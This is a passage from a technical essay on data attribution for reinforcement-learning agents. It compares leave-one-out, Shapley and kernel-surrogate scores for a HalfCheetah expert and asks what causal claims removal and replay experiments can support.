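Leave-one-out attributes the trade-off to crouches and leaps, while Shapley values attribute more of it to long strides. At equal weights, the Reward Attribution Score is 0.14 for crouches and 0 for long strides. When Shapley values replace the removal effects, the score is 0.07 for crouches and 0.105 for long strides.

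Both calculations are correct. An engineer who wants to know the effect of deleting long strides from the full dataset should use leave-one-out, which correctly gives zero. The Shapley value of 300 is a share of a total and doesn't predict the effect of that deletion. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total that satisfies a set of four axioms.

The Shapley axioms require the values to add up to the total and to be linear. Linearity lets a researcher treat objectives separately. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses it to analyse each test case by itself and then combine the results, and the same works for returns. At equal weights, the Shapley value of long strides for the weighted return is 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 120 = 90. The absolute value in the Reward Attribution Score is not linear, so a researcher should calculate the signed values for each objective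 first and take the absolute value last.

Shapley values still depend on how the clustering algorithm divides the data. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that a copy of an example gets as much credit as the original. Suppose k-means splits long strides into two clusters, either of which is enough for running. Each of the three substitutes now has a value of 200, so long strides get 400 in total and quick strides get 200, although the recordings are the same. Splitting leaps the same way instead lowers their total from 200 to 133, and crouches get 267.

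The Shapley calculation also needs a return for the empty dataset. The invented example avoids this by always including walking, but TREX would have to use an untrained network. If an untrained HalfCheetah hardly moves, it earns about 500 for speed and nearly 2,500 for energy. The full-data policy at equal weights earned 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for energy, so the Shapley values of its three clusters would have to add up to about +1,280 and −370. The average cluster would then have a positive value for speed and a negative one for energy simply because moving takes energy.

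### Predicting the result of retraining

The number of subsets doubles with every added cluster. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, who introduced the objective conflict coefficient, therefore train a *surrogate*, a cheap model that predicts a policy's performance from a list of what its training data contained. The method of Zhang and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train one reference policy on everything.
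2. Draw n random subsets, each written as a list S of ones and zeros for the items it includes and omits.
3. Estimate the performance of each subset from policy gradients, without retraining.
4. Fit a kernel ridge regression to these estimates.
5. Score each item by averaging the predicted performance of subsets that include it.

The regression in step 4 starts from the similarity between every two subsets:

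Ψᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖Sᵢ − Sⱼ‖²)

The squared distance is just the number of items on which the subsets differ. With Zhang and colleagues' setting of γ = 0.1, the similarity is 0.90 for subsets that differ in one item and 0.61 for subsets that differ in five. If V is the list of estimated performances and I is the identity matrix, the prediction g(S) for any subset is

α = (Ψ + λI)⁻¹V

g(S) = α₁ exp(−γ‖S₁ − S‖²) + … + αₙ exp(−γ‖Sₙ − S‖²)

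The constant λ, also 0.1, stops the model from fitting every random error. Because the prediction draws mainly on similar subsets, the model can learn that crouches help only when leaps are present. A linear surrogate can't represent this because it adds a fixed amount for each item. On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues' linear kernel had a fitting loss of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the quadratic, cubic and exponential kernels. The quadratic kernel represents interactions between pairs, so these interactions seem to explain most of the improvement.

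The average in step 5 ranks items sensibly even without subtraction. If each of the four invented clusters is in half of the subsets, the average speed return is 1,700 for subsets with long strides and 1,650 for subsets with crouches. The overall average, 1,550, is midway between the averages with and without any given cluster, so a cluster with a higher average also has a larger difference between the two. In this example, the ranking agrees with the Shapley values.

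Zhang and colleagues' appendix describes another score, the predicted gain from adding one objective to the target objective alone. Such a score would miss gains that come only from adding several objectives together, just as adding only leaps to a dataset of walking would bring no gain.

Step 3 saves the most computation. At each recorded step, let φ be the direction in which to change the reference policy's parameters to make the recorded action more likely. Let A be the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and let y be 1 if A is positive and −1 if it is negative. For each subset, the program finds the parameter change Δ that minimises the average of

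|A| × log(1 + exp(−y φ·Δ))

This loss is small when the change makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The estimated performance is the negative of the smallest loss. Random projection compresses the gradients to far fewer numbers, so the calculation takes seconds.

The estimate relies on the policy changing almost linearly with its parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the error was about 2 per cent or less for parameter changes of up to 1 per cent, but rose to around 10 per cent for changes of up to 5 per cent. TREX trains every complementary policy from scratch, so the parameters of these policies could be much further from those of the full-data policy.

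The estimate is also based on a loss rather than a return, and the program calculates that loss on the subset's own samples. If every action in a subset turned out about as expected, the advantages and the loss are close to zero, so the subset gets a high estimate although it offers little to learn. Only a comparison with real training can show whether the estimates are useful.

### How good were the predictions?

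Zhang and colleagues compared predicted and true gains using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Test | Items removed | Kernel method | Best listed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Source tasks | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Meta-World | Source tasks | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
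| Synergy task | Objectives | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Trajectories | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.70 ± 0.40 |
| Fruit Tree | Trajectories | 0.81 ± 0.18 | 0.75 ± 0.45 |

Minigrid consists of grid worlds, and the Meta-World test uses ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. Removing a source task or an objective is very different from removing a behaviour segment. The last two tests, from the appendix, are the closest to TREX because Zhang and colleagues removed trajectories. In those tests, the kernel method beat TracIn, which compares gradients during training, by an average of only 0.05 or 0.06. Its results also varied less than half as much as TracIn's, which may be the more useful advantage.

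Zhang and colleagues claim a 50 per cent improvement in correlation over existing methods for Minigrid and Meta-World together. The improvement over the best listed baseline is 11 per cent in Minigrid and 13 per cent in Meta-World.

Even the kernel method's reported lead in Meta-World may be overstated. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) had already reported the same Meta-World figures for the kernel method, influence functions (the 0.71 baseline) and TracIn, but it gave linear surrogates a correlation of 0.76. The later table gives linear surrogates a correlation of 0.42 and a reward of 15.8 when they are used to choose training tasks. Both numbers match the earlier paper's results for a different method, TRAK. If the row is mislabelled, the kernel method's lead is 0.04.

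The largest difference comes from a task that Zhang and colleagues built to contain synergy. Twelve objectives, numbered 0 to 11, are arranged around a clock face, and each rewards movement in its direction. The target is objective 0, at the top. Objectives 3 and 9 point right and left, so they cancel out, but when both are active the agent gets a bonus of five times its upward movement.

When the kernel method chose the training objectives, the agent received a reward of 5.85. The highest possible reward for moving straight up with objectives 0, 3 and 9 is 6, so the method almost certainly found the pair. When TracIn and linear surrogates chose the objectives, the agent received 2.65 and 2.67, close to the 2.73 available from the target and its two neighbours on the clock. These figures include reward from the other chosen objectives. The reward for upward movement alone can't average more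 than 1, so the kernel method's higher figure doesn't mean that the agent became better at the target.

The poor result for linear surrogates is surprising. If each objective is in half of the subsets, the bonus is available in half of those that include objective 3 and in none of those that omit it. A linear model fitted to the real rewards should therefore give objective 3 a high score, even though it can't represent the interaction. Linear surrogates and TracIn also have identical correlations here, 0.16 ± 0.04. If this row is mislabelled too, the test has no proper linear baseline, and the gap of 0.75 is weak evidence of any benefit from modelling interactions.

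### Fitting one model per objective

Zhang and colleagues define the performance of a subset S as

V(S) = average over preference weights w of J(π_S; w)

where π_S is the policy trained on S and J is its weighted return. With two objectives and evenly distributed weights, this is half the speed return plus half the energy return. Long strides in the invented dataset have Shapley values of +300 for speed and −120 for energy, which average to +90. A behaviour that added 90 to both returns would get the same score. The kernel method as published therefore doesn't show a trade-off, however accurate its predictions are.

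A researcher could fit one surrogate to the speed returns and another to the energy returns. If each sampled subset has a retrained policy, the second surrogate adds almost no computation, because one test run provides both returns, and both fits use the same matrix (Ψ + λI)⁻¹. With gradient estimates, the researcher would need separate advantages for speed and energy. The resulting losses would not be in units of return, so the researcher would have to justify a common scale before subtracting one from the other, as the Reward Attribution Score does with its deviations.

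### What each approach costs

The next table gives the number of policies to train for one preference setting, including the full-data policy.

| Clusters | Single removals | Single and paired removals | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 63 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,575 |

Rajapakse and colleagues note that the computation their method needs grows linearly with the number of clusters. Exact Shapley values for all nine of their settings would require training 175 policies instead of 42. The extra training runs would also reduce the effect of chance. If the returns of separately trained policies vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, and the untrained policy's return is treated as fixed, a leave-one-out effect has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, while a cluster's Shapley value in a setting with three clusters has one of about 0.67σ. The advantage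 would be smaller if policies trained on a single cluster varied more than the others.

With many clusters, researchers can sample random orders instead of using every order. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) shows that r² log(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders are enough, where r is the range of a cluster's possible contributions, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Keeping the error to at most a tenth of the range, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 185 orders. For 20 clusters, that means up to about 3,500 policies.

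Gradient estimates take much less computation than full training on the subsets. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), which introduced the estimator that Zhang and colleagues use, reports up to 26 times fewer arithmetic operations. Zhang, Duan and Zhang measured a running time of about a minute for the kernel method in Meta-World.

This saving matters most for attributing returns to hundreds of separate segments. With three clusters, a researcher can train a small policy on each of the seven non-empty subsets, so no surrogate is needed. With six, a researcher could train policies on perhaps 30 of the 63 subsets, fit one kernel model per objective to the policies' actual returns, and test the predictions on a few of the remaining subsets.

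## Which causal claims can a removal score support?

A removal score compares results with and without something, so the causal claim it can support depends on what the researcher removed. Rajapakse and colleagues delete recordings of an already trained expert, but leave the expert and its own training data unchanged.

A reader could still draw four different causal claims from the high score for HalfCheetah's slow hops. The table orders them by how much evidence each needs.

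| Subject of the claim | Example | What a researcher would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained policy | A small network that copies the recordings without slow hops runs faster than one that copies them all | The recordings |
| The expert's behaviour | The expert would run faster if it stopped hopping | The expert's actions while it runs |
| The expert's training history | The expert runs at this speed because its training data contained slow hops | The expert's training data |
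| The expert's reasons | The expert hops because hopping saves energy | What the expert's network computes or expects |

TREX changes only the recordings, so its scores are direct evidence only about the retrained policies. The other claims need further assumptions or a different experiment.

### Deleting a behaviour deletes other things too

Even if repeated seeds and random removals had confirmed that deleting cluster 0 makes the copy faster, the hops might not be the reason. A segment contains the states the robot passed through as well as its movements. If HalfCheetah hopped mainly when starting from rest, deleting the hops would also delete most examples of how to start, and the new policy would have little training data for the beginning of every episode.

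Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this kind of manipulation a *fat-hand* intervention, a term from causal modelling for an intervention that changes other relevant parts of the system besides its intended target. In their example, moving a game character also changes its distance from everything else on the screen.

A researcher could limit the side effects by replacing the hops instead of deleting them. TREX's expert takes the preference weights as an input, so the researcher could return the simulator to the start of each hop, run the expert from there with more weight on speed, and replace the old recording with the new one. The amount of data and the starting states would stay the same. The result would compare hopping with one particular alternative, which is clearer than comparing it with missing data.

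### The copy and the expert

A removal score can support a claim about the expert's behaviour only if the full-data policy copies the expert faithfully, and in several settings the two policies' returns differ noticeably. Even matching returns would be weak evidence of a faithful copy, because policies with similar returns can move very differently. Rajapakse and colleagues mention deviations in actions as well as rewards in their abstract, but the published tables contain only returns. Comparing the torques that the expert and the copy choose in the same states would be a more direct check.

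The recordings also differ slightly from the expert's behaviour because 5 per cent of the recorded actions are random. As a result, about 64 per cent of the 20-step segments contain at least one action that the expert did not choose. If the random torques average zero, a copy that minimises squared error would apply torques about 5 per cent smaller than the expert's.

A copy could match the expert perfectly in ordinary running and still lead us to the wrong conclusion about hops. Suppose the expert often lands awkwardly and hops to regain its balance. A policy trained only on the long strides might learn to land cleanly and so run faster without hops. The expert would still land awkwardly, so if something stopped it from hopping, it might topple forward and run more slowly. The retrained policy's higher speed would therefore not show that hops slow the expert down.

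### The recordings and the training data

Explaining why the expert came to behave as it does requires examining the dataset it learned from, not the recordings it later produced.

For example, suppose a labelling error gave some walking episodes in the dataset falsely high energy rewards. The expert learns which actions go with which returns, so it might walk whenever a user asked for a high energy return. When the expert was later recorded, the simulator would label its walking correctly. Deleting the recordings of walking could show that walking affects the copy's returns, but no deletion from these recordings could reveal the error.

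To test a claim about training history, a researcher would have to delete episodes from the expert's own dataset and retrain the expert, as Deshmukh and colleagues did with their agents. This takes far more compute than training small copies, but the experiment is well defined because the rest of the dataset stays the same whatever the expert learns from it.

That condition fails for agents that collect their own data as they learn. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two effects that a researcher might measure in this case:

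- *Replay* weakens or suppresses the agent's update from one event, then trains the agent on the same later data as before.
- *Intervention* makes the same change, then lets the altered agent collect new data. It averages the result over everything that could happen from that point on.

In both cases the event itself stays in the agent's past. Only its effect on learning changes. For a small change in the event's weight, Rege proves that

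effect under intervention = average effect under replay + Σ (change in the probability of a future) × (result of that future)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of later data. The last term is missing from replay because replay never lets the probabilities change.

### Why more replays do not help

Rege shows with a two-round example that replaying every possible sequence of later data is not enough to recover the missing term.

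The first round is always the same. After it, the learner's internal number is 0 if the learner updates normally and −1 if the researcher suppresses the update. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability σ(γ × that number) and 0 otherwise, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and γ is a constant that differs between environments. The value returned in the second round is the final result.

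In a normal run the internal number is 0, so the probability of a 1 is one half in every environment. Every replay gives an effect of zero, whatever γ is, because the fixed record already contains the final result and suppressing the first update can't change it. But if the altered learner goes through a new second round, the probability of a 1 falls to 0.12 when γ is 2 and rises to 0.88 when γ is −2. A researcher who had every replay, and knew how likely each future was in the normal run, could not tell these two environments apart.

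### Opposite signs in a two-armed bandit

Replay can even get the direction wrong. Rege proves this with a *bandit*, a minimal learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms, each with an unknown chance of a reward. After a rewarded choice, the log-odds of choosing that arm again rise by the learning rate divided by the agent's previous probability of choosing it. After an unrewarded choice, the log-odds stay the same.

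The agent starts with a probability of 1/4 of choosing arm 1, so its log-odds are −ln 3. It chooses arm 1 and gets a reward. The first learning rate is (ln 3)/4, and dividing this by 1/4 gives ln 3. The log-odds therefore rise by ln 3 to 0, which is a probability of 1/2.

Rege's proof then requires a second learning rate above 1, an arm 1 that always gives a reward, and an arm 0 that gives one almost as often. A learning rate of 1.5 and a 90 per cent chance of reward from arm 0 meet these conditions. The next table shows the agent's progress through the second round, with and without its first update.

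| Second round | Probability in the normal run | Final probability of arm 1 with the first update | Final probability of arm 1 without it | Probability if the altered agent chooses for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.250 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.675 |
| Arm 0, no reward | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.075 |

In the normal run, the average final probability of choosing arm 1 is 0.523. Replay keeps the probabilities of the normal run but uses the final results without the first update, which gives an average of 0.528. By this measure, the agent would have done slightly better if it had ignored its first reward. Intervention uses the probabilities in the last column and gives 0.296, so ignoring the reward would have made the agent much worse.

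Replay goes wrong because each update is divided by the probability of the chosen arm. Without its first update, the agent still has only a 1/4 chance of choosing arm 1. When replay forces it to choose arm 1, the log-odds rise by 6 instead of 3 and overshoot the normal result. If the agent chose freely, it would pick arm 1 half as often as in the normal run and would usually miss that large update. The signs also differ for small changes. For a slight increase in the weight of the first reward, Rege's formulas give a rate of −0.010 under replay and +0.226 under intervention.

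The theorem holds, but Rege's informal account of the reversal does not match the proof. In that account, an agent gets no reward from the worse arm and corrects itself by moving to the better one. Under the stated update rule, a missing reward changes nothing, and the proof instead uses a rewarded choice of the better arm.

### When replay is good enough

Intervention and average replay coincide exactly if later data do not depend on what the agent has learned, as in offline training. Rege's objection therefore doesn't affect Deshmukh and colleagues' removals or the policies that TREX trains on fixed recordings.

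They also nearly coincide when learning is slow. In the bandit, if every choice keeps a probability between c and 1 − c and the learning rates are small enough, Rege proves that the gap is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate. The bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is less useful for long training runs. With c at 0.2 and all learning rates at 0.01, the gap in the final probability of arm 1 is at most 0.0008 when one round remains. The replay effect can be as large as 0.0125, so the approximation could be useful. With 100 rounds left, the bound is 7.8, more than 600 times the largest possible replay effect, so it gives no useful guarantee. The real gap may be much smaller.

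Rege also identifies a class of problems in which researchers can calculate an intervention's effect from ordinary training records alone. The agent must influence its later data only through its choice of actions, and every future possible after the change must have been possible before it. The researchers must also know the learning rule, the agent's action probabilities and how to evaluate the final agent. They can then weight each recorded future by its probability under the altered agent divided by its probability under the normal agent. For example, if the normal agent chose an action with probability 0.5 and the altered agent would have chosen it with probability 0.4, the record gets a weight of 0.8.

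HalfCheetah's physics does not depend on the policy's parameters, so an agent that learned to control it by trial and error could belong to this class. But the ratios multiply over the whole training run, so a hundred choices with a ratio of 0.8 each give a record a weight of about two in ten billion. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the full distribution of possible training runs, whereas most projects have records of only a few.

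### A shorter question about recent experience

*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids most of this difficulty by analysing one round of training at a time. It studies PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. What the agent learns from a batch can't change that batch, so replay and intervention give the same result within a round.

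The method gives each record in the batch an influence score:

influence = sum of ∇f · ∇L over the updates that use the record

Here L is the record's contribution to the training objective, f measures the behaviour to be explained, and both gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters. The score is positive if training on the record moves the policy in a direction that increases f. For explaining an action, f is the logarithm of the action's probability. For explaining performance, f is the batch average of the actions' log-probabilities, each weighted by the action's estimated advantage.

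The scores made wrong advantage estimates a plausible explanation for the harm, since many of the most harmful records had them. For example, the algorithm had rated a move away from the goal as better than average. When the researchers removed all records with negative scores from a single round and repeated that round's updates, test returns usually improved.

They then filtered records in every round and let the improved policy collect the next batch. Across six standard environments, from a frozen-lake grid to a two-legged walker, training with filtering matched ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Dropping a similar share of records at random made training worse than dropping none. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the results for the standard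 environments are averages over only three seeds and the researchers reported the best of several filtering rates.

The filtering experiment is an intervention with fresh data, since the altered agent then collects its own experience. It tests a rule for discarding records. The result is good evidence that following the rule speeds up training, but it doesn't show how any one record affected the final policy. *A Snapshot of Influence* states that its framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

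Rege classifies attribution methods by the unit they credit, what happens to later data after the change, and the result they measure. The next table applies this scheme to the methods discussed here. The entries for *A Snapshot of Influence* and the intervention effect follow Rege's classification.

| Method | Unit | Later data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of training trajectories | Fixed | The retrained agent's action in a given state |
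| Rajapakse and colleagues | A cluster of segments recorded from a finished expert | Fixed | The returns of a policy that imitates the expert |
| *A Snapshot of Influence* | One record in the latest batch | A short local window | An action or the return at a nearby stage of training |
| Rege's intervention effect | One event in the agent's training | The altered agent collects new data | The final trained agent |

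Rege connects the local and the complete questions with a number L, the number of rounds for which the altered agent influences the data it receives. After those rounds, new data arrive as they would have in the normal run. Setting L to zero gives average replay, and setting it to all the remaining rounds gives the full intervention. Rege interprets *A Snapshot of Influence* as an approximation with a small L. That is enough for an engineer deciding which records to drop from today's batch, but explaining why the finished robot leaps requires a larger L.

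### Behaviour does not determine reasons

Rajapakse and colleagues make a claim about the agent's reasons when they describe opposing changes as evidence of its internal trade-off logic. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for such claims. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a robot surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death, because not operating would not have been as good for the robot as operating, even if the patient had been guaranteed to die either way.

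Applied to HalfCheetah, the test asks whether a long stride would become just as good for the expert if it were guaranteed to save as much energy as a hop. Deleting recordings can't answer this. Imagine two experts that behave identically. One hops because its network predicts that hopping will save energy, and the other hops because its training data contained hops in similar states. Their recordings are the same, so with the same clusters the retrained policies and the scores would also be the same. (TREX uses the expert's own network to form the clusters, so different internal workings could change which segments are grouped together. That still wouldn't reveal why the expert hops.)

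Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) make a related argument in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* about agents that do have action values. They prove that if a problem has more than one optimal policy, the expected future events an agent's values are based on can't in general be recovered after training.

The proof uses an agent that makes two moves, each either up or down. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, and the mixed routes earn 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and the starting point has a value of 2 whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice.

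The example shows only that one cannot infer the route from a single value, which is a narrower conclusion than the theorem's wording suggests. Someone who knew all the action values and the rules could still work out that an agent that goes up first will go up again. But a prediction of what the agent will do can differ from the experience that produced its values, and Yau and colleagues are interested in that experience.

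Their remedy is to record more during training. Alongside each action value, the program keeps a *belief map*, which lists how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action afterwards. It updates both by the same rule. Multiplying each expected number of visits by the corresponding reward and adding up the results gives the value. In the example, the map for going up lists the first move once, with a reward of 0, and the second upward move once, with a reward of 2. The total is 2, and the map also shows the route.

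Yau and colleagues prove that the belief map and value agree throughout training if both are tables that start at zero. The agreement is only approximate for neural networks, because they start from random numbers. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated the risk of going over 21, which watching it play would not have revealed.

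TREX's expert is a decision transformer with no action values, and nobody recorded a belief map while it trained, so the recordings alone don't establish why it acted as it did. A researcher could still investigate this by examining its network or changing its inputs.

### How causal readings of saliency maps fared

Researchers have over-interpreted explanations of this kind before. Atrey and colleagues surveyed papers that explain game-playing agents with saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims not only described the agent's "focus" but also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

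Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to break bricks, the map is bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it. The bright area didn't reliably follow, and its brightness depended on where the tunnel was, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

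In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the displayed score mattered to the agent, but not how it mattered. A third explanation, that enemies become brighter on the map as they get closer, failed even before any intervention because there was no consistent relationship between brightness and distance.

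TREX provides better support for causal claims than a saliency map because it includes a real intervention, the deletion and retraining. But it can still tempt readers to infer what the agent is doing from a number and a few video frames. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such an explanation as a claim that links the highlighted feature, what the agent has learned and a testable behaviour. For cluster 0, the claim might be that slow hops score highly because the expert uses them to save energy, so preventing them should raise the expert's speed return and lower its energy return.

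### Preventing a behaviour while the expert runs

That prediction can be tested on the expert itself, without training any new policy:

1. Run the expert and assign its most recent steps to a cluster as they happen, using TREX's encoder and cluster centres.
2. When a slow hop begins, save the state of the simulator.
3. Continue once with the expert in full control. Then return to the saved state and continue with a different action whenever the expert would hop.
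4. Compare the two continuations on both objectives, and repeat this for many hops.
5. As a control, override the expert equally often at moments when it is not hopping.

Starting both continuations from the same state removes the variation between episodes. If speed rises and energy saving falls more than in the control, hops do slow the expert down. If both returns fall, the expert probably needs its hops for something else, such as keeping its balance.

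Replacing a hop by setting all torques to zero would be another fat-hand intervention, because a limp robot soon reaches states that the expert has never encountered. A better substitute would be the action the expert chooses when given slightly more weight on speed, as long as it isn't also a hop. Step 1 is also difficult in practice because a hop may be half over before the encoder can recognise it, so the researcher might need a separate program that predicts hops from their first few steps.

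A decision transformer also adjusts its actions to the return it has left to earn. Suppose the user asks for a speed return of 2,000 over 500 steps, and the robot normally earns 1,000 in the first half. If preventing hops raises that to 1,200, the remaining target falls from 1,000 to 800, and the robot may slow down to meet it. The total could then stay at 2,000 even though hops slow the robot. To separate the effect of hops from this adjustment, the researcher could measure speed over the 20 steps after each prevented hop, or give the network the same remaining target in both continuations.

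### Planting a behaviour with a known effect

Another experiment tests the scoring method on a problem with a known answer. A researcher could add a lamp to HalfCheetah's input, as a number that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The lamp doesn't affect the physics, and it is always off in the ordinary recordings. The researcher adds segments in which the lamp is on and the robot sprints, then tests every policy in episodes where the lamp is on half the time.

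Suppose the robot earns 3 for speed and 4.4 for energy per step at its usual pace, and 5 and 3.4 when it sprints. Over 500 steps, a policy that has learned to respond to the lamp should have returns of 2,000 for speed and 1,950 for energy. A policy trained without the planted segments should run at its usual pace throughout, with returns of 1,500 and 2,200. The deviations are 0.25 for speed and −0.128 for energy, so at equal weights the planted cluster should have a Reward Attribution Score of about 0.19.

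The researcher could also plant a decoy, a second lamp that comes on while the robot runs at its usual pace. Removing the segments where this lamp is on should change nothing, so the decoy should score close to zero. If the clustering algorithm mixed the sprints with other segments, or the decoy outranked the sprints, the method would have failed on an easy case.

Switching the lamp on could disturb the policy at random and spoil the test. If the lamp's input was always 0 during training, the network never adjusted the parameters attached to it, so they still have their random initial values. Setting those parameters to zero before training would prevent this.

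Planting the lamp in the recordings tests whether TREX correctly measures effects on retrained policies. To test claims about training history, the researcher would plant the lamp episodes in the expert's own dataset and train the expert with and without them. The difference in the expert's returns would be the true effect, which the researcher could compare with TREX's score for the recorded sprints. A mismatch would be stronger evidence than a match, which would be encouraging but not conclusive because natural behaviours overlap with and depend on other behaviours more than a lamp-triggered sprint does.

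### A source of hypotheses

Arguably, TREX can be useful without proving anything about the expert's reasons. Atrey and colleagues similarly recommend saliency maps for exploring an agent's behaviour rather than explaining it. *A Snapshot of Influence* shows that scores without a clear counterfactual meaning can still improve training when someone acts on them and checks the result.

This reply is convincing for some uses. An engineer who plans to train a small policy from an expert's recordings wants to know what happens if the slow hops are left out, which is what TREX measures. A score can also point to a behaviour that nobody had thought to examine. The engineer can then watch the segments and decide whether to run an experiment.

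To help choose which behaviours to test, though, the score must save work and be reliable enough not to discard important behaviours. Redundancy can give an important behaviour a score of zero. TREX found only three to six clusters in each setting, so a researcher with a simulator could prevent the expert from performing each behaviour in turn, without training any new policies. In that case, the clusters are useful because they suggest what to test, but the retraining needed to score them adds little. Removal scores are more valuable when experimenting on the expert is impossible or unsafe, for instance when only its recordings survive or when it controls a real robot that could fall.
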